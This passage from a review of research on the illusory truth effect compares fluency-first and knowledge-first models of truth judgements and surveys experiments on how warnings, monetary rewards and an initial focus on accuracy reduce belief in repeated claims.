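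$$P_{\text{fluency first}}(\text{true}) = F + (1-F)(1-K)G$$

In the knowledge-first model, the person retrieves the right answer with probability K, and fluency and guessing come into play only if that fails:

$$P_{\text{knowledge first}}(\text{true}) = (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)G]$$

"First" here refers to priority. The models specify which process determines the answer when either could, but not which one starts sooner.

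For statements people were likely to know, the 2015 estimates were K = 0.72 and G = 0.21, with F = 0.35 for new statements and 0.44 for repeated ones. The table shows both trees with the values for a new false statement.

| What decides | Answer | Fluency first | Knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | "True" | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Knowledge | "False" | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| A guess | "True" | 0.04 | 0.04 |
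| A guess | "False" | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The chance of wrongly answering "true" is therefore about 0.39 if fluency comes first and 0.14 if knowledge does. Repeating the statement raises F to 0.44, which increases the chance from 0.39 to 0.47 in the fluency-first model but only from 0.14 to 0.16 in the knowledge-first model. If K were 1, so that people always had the answer available, repetition would have no effect in the knowledge-first model, but people would still get 44% of the repeated falsehoods wrong in the fluency-first model.

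The order in which people use knowledge and fluency makes no difference for true statements, so only responses to false statements can distinguish the models. When a statement is true, knowledge and fluency both lead to "true", so a person answers "false" only if they use neither and guess wrongly. The chance of that is (1−F)(1−K)(1−G) in both trees. With the 2015 values, people would accept 86% of new true statements and 88% of repeated ones.

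The two models make different predictions about accuracy, measured as the share of true statements that people accept minus the share of false ones they accept. In the knowledge-first model this difference is K, however large F is. Repetition makes people say "true" more often, but by the same amount for true and false statements, which psychologists call a response bias. In the fluency-first model the difference is (1−F)K, which falls from 0.47 to 0.40 with repetition, so people get worse at telling true statements from false ones.

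### The 2015 experiment

The second experiment in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* was designed to test which of the trees better fit people's judgements. Participants could judge each of 176 statements only as "true" or "false". Half of the statements were true, half concerned facts that people were likely to know according to norms from earlier samples, and participants had already seen half in the exposure phase. Each of the eight combinations contained 22 statements. For example, "Billy the Kid's last name is Garrett" was a false statement about a fact that few people were likely to know.

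The researchers fitted each tree to the eight shares of "true" answers. They let K differ between known and unknown statements and F differ between new and repeated ones, but kept G the same throughout. Each model therefore has five parameters to estimate from eight observations, which leaves three degrees of freedom to test its fit.

The statistic G² measures how far a model's predictions are from the data, and it is zero when they match perfectly. If a model with three degrees of freedom is correct, G² should average about 3 and exceed 7.8 only one time in twenty. The fluency-first model had a G² of 2.54, and the knowledge-first model had 185.59. In the worked example above, the knowledge-first model uses the fluency-first model's estimates. Here, each model was fitted with its own best values, so those estimates can't explain the knowledge-first model's poor fit.

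The numbers in that example do help to explain why the knowledge-first model fails, though. The fluency-first estimates match the data closely, so people must have accepted roughly 86% of the new true statements they were likely to know and 39% of the false ones. In the knowledge-first model, K has to equal the 47-point difference between those two rates. People would then lack the answer to 53% of the false statements, and they would have to say "true" to nearly three quarters of those to accept 39% overall. But they said "true" to only about half of the statements they knew nothing about. The model uses one rate for both sets of statements, so it can't match either.

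Gronau and colleagues later reanalysed the answers of 39 participants. The original analysis had pooled everyone's answers, which can mislead when people differ, so they gave each participant their own values of K, F and G. The answers were more than 10⁴² times more likely under the fluency-first model than under the knowledge-first model. This Bayes factor compares only those two models, so it isn't evidence against a better version of the knowledge-first model.

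### What the knowledge-first model assumed

Schmidt and Heck found two problems with the original knowledge-first model. (Heck was also one of the authors of the Bayesian reanalysis.)

The first problem is that the model is not identifiable, meaning that different values of its probabilities fit the same data equally well. People without knowledge can answer "true" through fluency (F) or by guessing (G), but the data show only the total probability of that answer, F + (1−F)G. If G is 0.21 and F is 0.35 for new statements and 0.44 for repeated ones, the totals are 0.49 and 0.56. Setting G to 0.49 and F to zero for new statements and 0.14 for repeated ones gives the same totals. Any estimate of how much people relied on fluency that came from fitting this model would therefore be arbitrary.

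Different sets of values give the same predictions in this model, so Schmidt and Heck fixed F at zero for new statements. F for repeated statements then measures only the additional effect of repetition. Fixing F makes the estimates meaningful, but it doesn't change the model's predictions, which are still wrong.

The second, more important problem is that both original models assume people are equally likely to retrieve the knowledge they need for a true statement and for a false one. There is no strong reason to expect this. Schmidt and Heck point out that people can easily reject the claim that the Mediterranean is the largest ocean on Earth, but that more will go wrong when the claim names the Atlantic. It may also be easier to recognise a correct answer than to think of it when the statement gives a wrong one.

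The knowledge-first model fitted the 2015 data very well when K could differ between true and false statements (G² = 1.06 with two degrees of freedom, p = 0.59). For statements people were likely to know, K was 0.68 for true ones and only 0.26 for false ones.

The next table shows how closely the two accounts can agree. Its figures for the revised knowledge-first model are based on the assumption that people who don't know the answer say "true" to 53% of new statements and 64% of repeated ones.

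| Share answered "true" | Fluency first | Knowledge first, revised |
|---|---|---|
| False, new | 39% | 39% |
| False, repeated | 47% | 47% |
| True, new | 86% | 85% |
| True, repeated | 88% | 89% |

So the same answers support two explanations. In one, people could retrieve the truth about 72% of these falsehoods but often went by fluency instead. In the other, they retrieved it for only about a quarter of them, and repetition influenced their judgements of the rest. Quiz results don't settle which explanation is right, because someone who picks the Pacific from a list of options may still not think of it when reading about the Atlantic. Knowledge neglect occurs in both explanations, but for different reasons.

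Neither set of estimates is entirely convincing. The 95% confidence interval for the figure of 0.26 runs from 0.05 to 0.48, so how much people knew remains very uncertain. The fluency-first estimates oddly imply that people relied on fluency for 35% of statements they had never seen in the experiment. Perhaps statements on familiar topics are easy to read anyway. But Schmidt and Heck note that F can partly make up for unequal knowledge of true and false statements, and in their own experiments the estimate for new statements was never above 0.05, so the 0.35 may be partly a product of the equal-knowledge assumption.

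### New tests of the two models

More than 800 publications have cited the 2015 article, but Schmidt and Heck knew of only a few that had retested its models. They ran three experiments, with 170, 208 and 240 participants, using 96 German trivia statements. People in an earlier sample had judged half of these statements correctly 89% of the time and had done barely better than chance on the other half.

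Participants first rated how interesting they found 36 statements. After a puzzle, they judged 72 statements as "true" or "false". As a new element, the researchers told one group that 70% of the statements were true and the other that 30% were, and chose the statements roughly to match. A coloured box on the screen kept reminding participants of the percentage. People who have to guess should say "true" more often if most statements are true, but the percentage doesn't give them the knowledge to tell which ones are. If the models measure what they are meant to, the percentage should therefore change G but not K, and probably not F.

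In the first experiment, the information had little influence on people's answers, and every version of both models fitted the data. The second experiment added small payments for correct answers and regular feedback on accuracy. The third tripled the payments and described the odds as 75% or 25%, which are easier to picture as three in four or one in four. These changes increased the information's influence, which made it easier to see where a model failed.

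| Misfit (G²) | Knowledge first, original | Knowledge first, revised | Fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 12.10 (p = 0.278) | 7.91 (p = 0.443) | 9.17 (p = 0.517) |
| Second experiment | 25.32 (p = 0.005) | 18.87 (p = 0.016) | 14.84 (p = 0.138) |
| Third experiment | 41.34 (p < 0.001) | 16.79 (p = 0.032) | 11.31 (p = 0.334) |

A low p-value means that a model fits badly. Before the second and third experiments, the researchers decided to reject a model only if p fell below 0.01. They therefore rejected the original knowledge-first model in both experiments and the revised one in neither. With the more usual threshold of 0.05, they would have rejected the revised model twice. The fluency-first model fitted every time, with two fewer estimates.

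That comparison pools everyone's answers. When Schmidt and Heck allowed participants to differ, the revised knowledge-first model did better in the first experiment and slightly better in the second, while the fluency-first model did better in the third. The comparison between the models is also slightly uneven, because only the knowledge-first model had separate values of K for true and false statements. Giving the fluency-first model separate values is hard because the data can't be used to tell whether unequal knowledge or fluency caused a drop in accuracy.

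The figures below compare the observed rises in "true" answers after repetition with the rises implied by the models' estimates. They are in percentage points, averaged over the six groups in the three experiments.

| Type of statement | Observed rise | Fluency first | Knowledge first, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, true | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Known, false | 9.5 | 11.7 | 6.0 |
| Unknown, true | 8.5 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
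| Unknown, false | 9.4 | 8.3 | 10.9 |

Repetition raised acceptance of known falsehoods about as much as it did for unknown falsehoods, and about twice as much as for known truths. This is hard to explain if knowledge always takes priority, and the revised knowledge-first model makes its largest error on known falsehoods. But the fluency-first model predicts too large a rise for those statements, and the observed rises fall between the two models' predictions in every row. The revised knowledge-first model is almost exactly right for known truths. The experiments favour the fluency-first model, though not by a wide margin.

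### What F measures

The information about the odds changed G, as it should have, but in the second and third experiments it also changed F. In the second experiment, the fluency-first model's estimate of F for repeated statements was 0.05 for people who expected 30% of statements to be true and 0.22 for those who expected 70%. In the third, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.26.

Participants learned the odds only after the exposure phase, so the odds could not have affected how well they took in the statements. It is also unclear why the odds would make people more likely to rely on the ease of reading a repeated statement. Schmidt and Heck conclude that F may not measure fluency, or at least not only fluency. The tree contains nothing specific to ease of reading, so F could equally reflect recognition, familiarity or the coherence that the referential theory describes, and "repetition first"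 would be a safer name for the model.

One possible explanation is that people interpret familiarity according to what they expect. If most statements in a list are true, having seen one before may seem good evidence that it is true, but weaker evidence if most are false. That would fit Unkelbach's view that people learn what ease of processing means. But F would then combine a feeling of familiarity with a decision about how far to trust it, and the tree can't separate the two.

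*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) also criticises the original knowledge-first model for not being identifiable, and compares revised versions of the models. Its reanalysis of seven data sets did not settle whether knowledge or ease of processing takes priority. The paper then reports two new experiments, with 198 and 126 participants. Repetition still raised belief in implausible falsehoods, but only slightly (d = 0.165). In the second experiment, helpful cues did not shrink the effect, and neither model fitted the answers well.

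Repetition had a small effect on belief in implausible falsehoods. A small effect is what we would expect if knowledge takes priority, because people have good reasons to reject such statements, but knowledge did not remove the effect entirely. The failure of the cues is also hard to reconcile with the view that people only need help recalling the right answer. Both models fit the data poorly, so their tree structures may be wrong.

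### Knowledge and repetition on one scale

In both trees, a person either retrieves the answer or doesn't, and either relies on fluency or ignores it. Alternatively, a person may form a single impression of how true a statement is, as in Fazio, Rand and Pennycook's simulation. Knowledge and repetition both shift that impression, and neither has priority.

Fazio, Rand and Pennycook used the point where the effect of repetition peaked to infer that repetition boosts the perceived truth of every statement equally. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, showed that the location of the peak was a weak test of this claim. If the boost were largest for statements of middling plausibility, the test would have detected this only 12% to 39% of the time with 80 statements and a fairly small boost.

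Aktepe and Heck therefore fitted four versions of the model directly to people's answers. In one version, repetition gave all statements the same boost. In the other three, the boost was largest for plausible, implausible or middling statements, respectively. The answers from the 2019 experiment were about 56 times as likely under the equal-boost version as under the one that peaked in the middle, and more than 1,000 times as likely as under either of the others. In a second data set, from another team, the answers were more than 100 times as likely under the equal-boost version as under any of the other three.

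Repetition could boost belief in all statements equally and still have only a slight effect on implausible falsehoods, because a small boost changes few answers when nearly everyone is sure that a statement is false. The slight effect therefore doesn't show that knowledge takes priority over ease of processing.

The result depends on how the hidden scale relates to the answers. Aktepe and Heck assumed, as in the simulation, that impressions follow a bell curve. With a logistic curve, which is also common and has slightly fatter tails, a boost that is equal on the bell curve's scale would look larger for very plausible and very implausible statements. Nobody can observe the impressions directly, so whether the boost is equal depends partly on the choice of scale.

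An equal boost for all statements also fits Schmidt and Heck's results fairly well. A boost of about 0.23 standard deviations would raise "true" answers by roughly 9 percentage points for unknown statements, 7 for known falsehoods and 6 for known truths. The figure for unknown statements is about right, but the observed increases were 9.5 points for known falsehoods and 4.4 for known truths, a larger difference than an equal boost predicts. Repetition may therefore also make people somewhat less able to use what they know.

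People may also differ in how they judge. Repetition had little effect on older adults who knew the answer, as the knowledge-first model predicts, while young adults seem closer to the fluency-first model. Schmidt and Heck propose sorting participants by the tree that describes them better and testing whether age predicts the result. If both kinds of people took part in their experiments, that would explain why the average fell roughly between the two models.

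## Do warnings and rewards for accuracy remove the effect?

If people often judge claims by how easy they are to process, even when they know better, telling them about the illusory truth effect might help more than teaching them facts. Warnings have reduced the effect in most experiments that tested them directly, often by about half, but none removed it. Paying people for correct answers didn't remove it either.

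Researchers have used two kinds of warning. In a falsity warning, the experimenter tells participants that some statements are false. In an effect warning, the experimenter describes the illusory truth effect and asks participants to resist it. People who hear only a falsity warning know to be careful, but they have no particular reason to be more suspicious of statements that seem familiar.

The timing of a warning also matters. A warning before the exposure phase can change how people first read the statements, but one before the test phase can change only how they judge what they have already read. Experimenters have warned people at both points that some statements are false. In the main experiments on warnings about the effect itself, they gave the warning just before the test.

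### What an effect warning asks of people

People can go wrong at each step of following a warning about the effect. They have to notice that a statement feels easy to read, realize that this is because they read it earlier, and correct their judgement by the right amount.

The feeling of ease is slight, so people may not notice it. If they do, they may not remember reading the statement in the exposure phase, especially after a week. They may also be unsure where the ease came from. "The thigh bone is the longest bone in the human body" might feel easy to read because it was on a list ten minutes ago, or because the reader learned it at school. In the second case the ease is a reasonable sign of truth, and a reader who ignored it would lose useful evidence.

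People also have to guess how much to correct, because they don't know what rating they would have given without the earlier reading. Suppose repetition raises a statement's rating from 3.5 to 3.8. The right correction is 0.3 points. If people subtract only 0.1, most of the effect remains, and if they subtract 0.5, they rate the statement as less true than if it were new.

*Untersuchungen zur zeitlichen Stabilität und zur Vermeidbarkeit der Wahrheitsillusion* (Calio, 2019), a German dissertation on the illusory truth effect, draws on the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke's general list of conditions for correcting a bias. People need to know that the bias exists, which way it pushes them and how strongly. They also need to be motivated and to have enough control over their own thinking. A warning about the illusory truth effect covers its existence and direction, but usually not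 its strength.

Among other biases, warnings have mostly failed against hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once one knows the outcome. They have worked much better against the misinformation effect, in which misleading details heard after an event distort people's memory of it. Calio cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies in which warnings given after the misleading details cut the effect to less than half, and removed it when researchers also explained the purpose of the experiment. But people in those studies could draw on their original memory of the event, while someone judging obscure trivia may have no relevant memory to check a claim against.

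In an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, people judged unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", to be more accurate than versions that didn't rhyme, probably because rhymes are easier to process. The difference disappeared when the researchers asked people to judge only the content and ignore the poetic quality. But rhyme may be easier to discount than repetition, because readers can see a rhyme on the page, whereas they have to remember having seen a claim before.

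### Experiments with effect warnings

*Unveiling the truth* (Nadarevic and Aßfalg, 2016) tested warnings about the illusory truth effect in two experiments. In the first, participants sorted trivia statements by topic and returned a week later to rate the truth of old and new ones. Just before the ratings, the researchers explained the effect to half of the participants and asked that half to prevent it by considering whether each statement had already appeared.

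The effect was less than half as large in the warned group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Calio notes that the experiment may have had too few participants to detect a difference. The result is therefore weak evidence that the warning failed, since a drop of more than half is about what one would hope for from a useful warning.

The second experiment had a much larger sample and no delay between the phases. Nadarevic and Aßfalg also added reminders, and control questions to check that participants had understood the warning. The warning again reduced the effect to less than half, this time significantly, but did not eliminate it. According to Calio, the warnings in these experiments had an effect of about f = 0.20. Cohen's f is another standardised measure, on which researchers conventionally call 0.10 small and 0.25 medium.

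The better result may not be due to the control questions and reminders, because the sample size and the delay also changed. A larger sample alone might have made the first experiment's result significant.

Nadarevic and Aßfalg also checked whether warned participants overcorrected by rating repeated statements as less true than new ones. They found no sign of this on average, though some people may have overcorrected while others hardly corrected at all. They concluded that people have some control over whether they treat ease as a sign of truth, but that warned participants did not disregard ease altogether.

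### Which process the warning changes

Warnings might reduce the effect by making people rely less on how easy a claim is to process, search their memory harder for the relevant fact, or become more reluctant to guess "true". Calio tried to separate these possibilities in an experiment with 167 people, later published with Lena Nadarevic and Jochen Musch.

Participants sorted 20 statements by topic and then immediately judged 40 statements as "true" or "false". Half of the 40 were easy for most people and half were difficult. Before the judgements, 82 of the participants read a warning about the effect. They learned from it that half of the repeated statements and half of the new ones were true, so repetition was no guide to truth in this task. They could continue only after correctly answering questions about the effect and their task.

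Unwarned participants called repeated statements true about 10 percentage points more often than new ones. Among warned participants, the difference was only 4 points (58% versus 54%) but still statistically significant (p = 0.018).

To find out what had changed, Calio used a version of the fluency-first model that allows for fluency only with repeated statements.

| Estimated probability | No warning | Effect warning |
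|---|---|---|
| Relying on fluency (F) | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Retrieving the answer, easy statements (K) | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Retrieving the answer, difficult statements (K) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guessing "true" (G) | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The warning reduced reliance on fluency by more than half and left the other two processes unchanged. This matters most for false statements that people could recognise as false. Based on these estimates, people would accept about 23% of such statements when they were new. Repetition would raise this to 40% without a warning but only to 30% with one. The warning made people more likely to use what they already knew.

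For difficult falsehoods, the estimates imply that the warning should shrink the rise from about 10 points to 4. But in the raw answers, Calio found no appreciable reduction for these statements and the largest reduction for easy falsehoods. Each participant judged only five repeated and five new statements of each type, so this difference may be partly noise. If it is real, warnings about the effect do least for the people who most need help, those who don't know the answer.

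Caution is also needed because Calio fitted only the fluency-first model, and because F may partly reflect how much people decide to trust a feeling of familiarity. An effect warning could plausibly change that decision without changing how familiar the statements feel.

The other problem is that Calio told only the warned group about prizes of €30 for the ten participants with the most correct answers. The prizes could therefore have contributed to the reduction, although the experiments on payment described below make it unlikely that they contributed much.

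Afterwards, the warned participants said how they had tried to resist the effect. About 38% had relied on knowledge, logic or plausibility, and 23% had treated repeated statements differently, for example by demanding more before calling them true. Another 20% had tried to ignore whether a statement was repeated. The rest reported other strategies, such as reading every statement twice, or described none that made sense. Calio suggests that people lacked an obvious method, which may be one reason part of the effect remained.

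People were also poor judges of how well they had resisted the effect. Nearly two thirds thought they had been rather or very successful, but these opinions had no reliable link with the size of the effect in their answers (r = −0.14, p = 0.22). This is partly because a single score is an unreliable measure of any one person's resistance. In two other experiments, Calio measured the same people's susceptibility on separate occasions and found little consistency.

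In the laboratory, participants see only bare statements, so warned people might do better if they had another cue. Nadarevic and Ziegler, in *Do warnings eliminate the truth effect for mock tweets…?*, tested this with a simulated Twitter feed in which some sources seemed more credible than others. The effect warning again reduced the influence of repetition but did not eliminate it. Participants took the source into account, but warned participants relied on it no more than the others did. As in Calio's experiment, the warning made people trust familiarity less but did not make them rely more on better evidence.

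### Warning people that some statements are false

Many experimenters routinely warn participants that some of the claims they will see are false. In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) suspected that these warnings made the illusory truth effect look smaller than it is in daily life, where false claims rarely come with a warning.

In the first experiment, 220 students read 36 trivia claims for five seconds each. The researchers first told about half of the students that half of the claims were true and half were false. The other students heard nothing about truth. Three to six days later, everyone rated the original claims and 36 new ones on a six-point scale, with no further warning.

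Repetition raised ratings by about 0.8 points in the unwarned group and about 0.4 in the warned group. The rise in the warned group is close to the average rise in the pooled responses in TED, as we would expect if most of those experiments included a warning or something like it.

Two further experiments, with 282 and 404 people recruited online, tested the timing of the warning. The phases were only 20 minutes apart. Some participants received the warning before both phases and others only before the test, and the second experiment also had a group with no warning. The table shows the share of claims that people rated on the "true" side of the scale.

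| Experiment | Falsity warning | New claims | Repeated claims | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 51% | 70% | 1.31 |
| First | Before exposure | 51% | 60% | 0.70 |
| Second | None | 48% | 78% | 1.70 |
| Second | Before the test only | 46% | 80% | 1.85 |
| Second | Before exposure and test | 53% | 65% | 0.72 |
| Third | Before the test only | 49% | 76% | 1.47 |
| Third | Before exposure and test | 50% | 61% | 0.64 |

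When Jalbert and colleagues combined the experiments, the effect was d = 0.68 with a warning before people first read the claims, 1.55 with a warning only before the test, and 1.42 with no warning. The early warning cut the effect by more than half, but warning people only before the test made no reliable difference.

Jalbert and colleagues had expected that a warning that some claims were false would have little effect if it came only at the time of the test. By then, people may already have accepted the claims as true. Being asked to judge whether claims are true also makes it obvious that some might be false, so the warning adds almost no information. A warning about the effect of repetition does add information at that point, because most people don't know that repetition is influencing them.

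People who got the early warning rated repeated claims as less true than unwarned people did, but rated new claims about the same, so the warning did not make them more sceptical in general. This suggests that the warning changed how they read the claims the first time, and that the change lasted for days.

It made no difference whether the researchers said that "half" or "some" of the claims were false. This is a little surprising if people decide how much weight to give a repetition based on how reliable its source is, as in Orchinik and colleagues' model, because a source that is sometimes wrong may still be fairly reliable, while one that is wrong half the time gives no information about which claims are true. Perhaps participants took "some" to mean roughly half, or perhaps they needed only a reminder that what they were about to read might not be true.

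The warnings made participants less willing to accept repeated claims, whether true or false, but did not help them tell the two apart. This isn't surprising, because Jalbert and colleagues had chosen ambiguous claims, and people in an earlier sample had called the false ones true just as often as the true ones. Greater caution cannot improve accuracy when people know nothing about the claims. A falsity warning might improve it when they know something, as the effect warning seems to have done for Calio's easy falsehoods, but these experiments did not test that.

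Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), of the University of Padua, have since repeated the basic result in an online experiment, reported in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*. A warning that half of the statements were false lowered ratings of repeated statements but did not change ratings of new ones.

They then asked whether absurd statements would make people suspicious of the others without their being told anything. In a second experiment, everyone received the warning, but the obscure statements appeared among others that were either blatantly true or blatantly false. People gave the obscure statements lower ratings when the surrounding statements were false than when they were true. Unlike the warning, the surrounding statements affected ratings of repeated and new statements alike. The same happened in a third experiment, which had no warning.

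Navarrete and colleagues conclude that warnings and the surrounding statements work in different ways. A warning makes people more sceptical when they first take in a statement, so repeating it later does less to make it seem true. The surrounding statements change how much people trust the whole list. If so, someone who reads an unfamiliar claim on a plainly unreliable website may trust it less overall, yet reading it again could still make it seem truer. Orchinik and colleagues, by contrast, found that repetition had less influence on people who had seen mostly false headlines. Their participants had gone through the headlines three times, which may have given them more chance to learn that familiar ones were often false.

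More extreme information can change how people interpret familiarity. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* describes experiments by Unkelbach and Stahl in which participants learned that every statement in the exposure phase was false. Participants then changed how they interpreted the ease of processing a statement to fit that instruction. The article adds that daily life rarely offers such a simple rule, because most settings mix true and false information.

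Phrasing a sentence as a question can also remove the suggestion that it is true. In an experiment with 325 people, Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) presented some sentences as questions instead of statements in the exposure phase. This greatly reduced the illusory truth effect, even when the sentences were questions only on first reading, but did not eliminate it. Like the findings on falsity warnings, this suggests that repetition increases belief in a claim more when people first read it as an assertion than when they first read it as an open question.

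### Why the meta-analysis found no clear difference

These results seem to conflict with the 2026 meta-analysis. Ye and colleagues compared studies with and without falsity warnings and found no reliable difference at either point.

| Falsity warning | Effect with warning (g) | Effect without warning (g) | Effect sizes with unknown instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 0.34 | 0.44 | 162 of 366 |
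| Before the test | 0.38 | 0.37 | 259 of 366 |

The figures for warnings before the test match the finding by Jalbert and colleagues that late falsity warnings made no difference. The results conflict on early warnings, although even there the average effect was somewhat smaller in studies that gave one. That difference was well within the range of chance.

The meta-analysis had 163 effect sizes from studies known to have given an early warning, but only 41 from studies known not to have given one. If we treat the two averages as independent, their confidence intervals imply that the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.25. Halving an effect of 0.44 would reduce it by 0.22, so the pooled data are compatible both with a warning that does nothing and with one that halves the effect. They are harder to reconcile with a drop as large as the 0.74 in Jalbert and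 colleagues' combined results. But that setup produced unusually large effects even with a warning, so the proportional reduction is probably a better guide than the absolute drop.

A more basic problem is that many articles on the illusory truth effect don't describe their instructions in enough detail to show whether participants received a warning. A reviewer raised this point in the meta-analysis's published *Peer Review File*, and objected that counting a study as "no warning" because its article doesn't mention one could put it in the wrong group.

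Unreported warnings could make warnings seem much less effective than they are. Suppose that a warning reduces the effect from 0.60 to 0.30, and that 60% of the studies with no reported warning did in fact give one. The average effect across all the studies with no reported warning would then be 0.42. That is only 0.12 higher than the 0.30 in studies with a reported warning, although the real benefit of a warning is 0.30.

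The same reviewer asked the team to analyse early and late warnings separately, since combining them would mix a warning that may work with one that probably doesn't. Ye and colleagues did so in the published version, and they recorded unclear cases as missing. They then statistically predicted each missing entry from the study's other features. This is better than assuming that there was no warning, but it cannot recover instructions that nobody reported.

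Another explanation, suggested by Ye and colleagues, is that warnings overlap with other features of an experiment. Participants who rate the truth of each statement on first reading already know that some may be false, so a warning adds little. If a warning mainly helps people who would otherwise just read the statements, an average over all studies will understate that benefit. The team could not test this properly because too few studies covered each combination of task and warning.

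Comparisons between studies are also weaker evidence than comparisons within them. Studies that gave a warning differed from the others in many ways, and Ye and colleagues could adjust only for the features they had coded. Jalbert and colleagues varied the warning within each experiment and kept the claims, the scale and the delay the same. Their results and the Padua replication are better evidence that an early warning that some claims are false reduces the effect. It is less clear how much such a warning helps people doing something other than reading, such as sorting statements by topic.

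The meta-analysis has no bearing on effect warnings, because Ye and colleagues excluded interventions designed to reduce the illusory truth effect.

### Paying people for correct answers

Perhaps people rely on how easy a claim is to process because they have little reason to think harder. Participants face no penalty for accepting a false claim about capybaras, and many may want to finish quickly. If so, paying them for accuracy should reduce the effect.

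In two experiments with 1,188 people in total, Brashier and Rand (2021) tested whether rewards for accuracy remove the effect. Repetition misled participants whether or not they could earn money for correct answers. It misled them even when the researchers mentioned the possible reward with each item, so they probably had not forgotten about the money.

Speckmann and Unkelbach reached a similar conclusion in a separate experiment, which they titled "Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect". Speckmann, in *Attenuating Truth Effect and Moses Illusion*, includes it alongside work on people's failure to notice errors in questions such as how many animals Moses took on the ark. (It was Noah.)

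Social pressure also failed to reduce the effect in a 1994 experiment by Boehm, which Calio describes. Boehm led half of the participants to expect that they would later defend their answers in front of their peers, but gave few details of how the instruction worked, so it is hard to know how seriously participants took it.

These failures make sense if lack of effort is not the main problem. Payment gives people a reason to be accurate, but it doesn't make them aware that repetition is misleading them. Someone who has learned that familiar claims are usually true may rely on familiarity to earn the money, particularly when they know nothing else about the subject. Trying harder could even make them focus more on familiarity.

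Payment might still help people who have already learned about the effect, since they know what to correct. Calio offered the €30 prizes for this reason, after Nadarevic and Aßfalg wondered whether their warned participants were motivated enough. Part of the effect remained in Calio's experiment too. Only four participants in the warned group admitted they hadn't tried to prevent it, and Calio excluded their answers from the analysis. It seems more likely that participants tried to resist the effect but didn't know how, or couldn't do it consistently from one statement to the next, than that they lacked motivation.

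## Does checking a claim on first reading protect people later?

Most of Calio's warned participants tried to resist the illusory truth effect, but many had no clear idea how. An accuracy focus gives people the specific task of judging whether each statement is true when they first see it. In most experiments, people who did this showed little or no effect of repetition a few minutes later. The protection lasted at least two days for known falsehoods, but it seems to wear off within a week for unfamiliar claims.

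An accuracy focus requires more thought than a falsity warning. People told that half of the statements are false can still read "The fastest land animal is the leopard" a little warily and move on without thinking of the cheetah. Rating the same sentence from "definitely false" to "definitely true" requires some basis for the rating, so people are more likely to search their memory and remember the cheetah.

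### Rating interest or rating truth

In four experiments, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020, *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*) had one group rate how interesting statements were and another rate how true they were. Everyone then judged the truth of those statements and of new ones. Both groups had been told that some statements were true and others false, so any benefit of rating truth was beyond what this warning alone provided. The analyses covered only the false statements.

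The first experiment had 103 online participants and used falsehoods that contradicted well-known facts. When participants began by rating how interesting statements were, they later gave repeated falsehoods an average of 2.85 on a six-point truth scale and new ones 2.69. When they began by rating truth, the averages were 2.69 and 2.74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also spent longer on each statement when rating its truth (5.6 seconds, against 4.1 for interest), so perhaps they had thought about it more.

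The second experiment added obscure falsehoods, such as "The twenty-first U.S. president was Garfield", to test whether an accuracy focus helps simply by making people think more or by bringing their knowledge to mind. Extra thought should help with obscure falsehoods too, while bringing knowledge to mind should help only when people have some. The 99 students answered "true" or "false". When they had first rated the statements for interest, repetition raised the share of "true" answers by 10 percentage points for falsehoods about well-known facts and 12 for obscure ones. When they had first rated the statements for truth, repetition lowered the share by 3 points for well-known facts, which could be chance, and raised it by 5 for obscure ones. This pattern suggests that the benefit depends on knowledge, but the formal test of that idea was not significant (p = 0.133).

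In the third experiment, with 68 students, the researchers added a knowledge check at the end. The fourth, with 89 students, was the same except for a two-day gap between the phases. The table shows the average truth ratings.

| Experiment | First rating | Known, new | Known, repeated | Unknown, new | Unknown, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no delay | Interest | 2.66 | 2.95 | 3.93 | 4.07 |
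| Third, no delay | Truth | 2.44 | 2.32 | 3.87 | 4.02 |
| Fourth, two days | Interest | 2.67 | 2.87 | 3.96 | 4.10 |
| Fourth, two days | Truth | 2.61 | 2.52 | 3.91 | 4.08 |

When people had first rated claims for truth, repetition no longer made known falsehoods seem truer, either immediately or two days later. Repetition raised ratings of unknown falsehoods by about 0.15 points, whichever task people had done first. This time the tests supported the idea that the benefit of rating truth first depends on knowledge (p = 0.006 and p = 0.033).

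Because the knowledge check came last, rating the truth of the leopard claim may have helped some people work out the answer, changing which facts counted as known. The first two experiments avoid this problem because they relied on norms, and known falsehoods showed the same pattern there. There is therefore fairly good evidence that focusing on accuracy protects people who know the answer. The evidence that it does nothing for those who don't is weaker, because it comes mainly from the two experiments with a knowledge check, and in the second experiment the effect on obscure falsehoods was less than half as large after truth ratings.

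### News headlines and content moderators

Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, repeated the comparison with real and fake news headlines. In the larger of their two experiments, with 403 people, the effect was d = 0.38 when people had first rated the headlines for interest and 0.13 when they had first rated them for truth. The smaller effect was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), so an accuracy focus may not have removed the effect entirely.

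Rating headlines for truth at the start removed the effect of repetition, but it did not make these participants better at telling true from false among the headlines they had already seen. On the four-point scale used at the end, repeated true headlines scored 0.62 points higher than repeated false ones among participants who had first rated headlines for interest, and 0.61 points higher among those who had first rated them for truth.

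Professional content moderators can also be swayed by repetition, even though their job might be expected to focus them on accuracy. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested staff of TaskUs, a company that reviews posts for large technology firms. In their first experiment, 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, rated how interesting COVID-19 headlines were and later judged their accuracy. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. Perhaps the job did not protect them because moderators often decide whether a post breaks a rule, not whether it is true.

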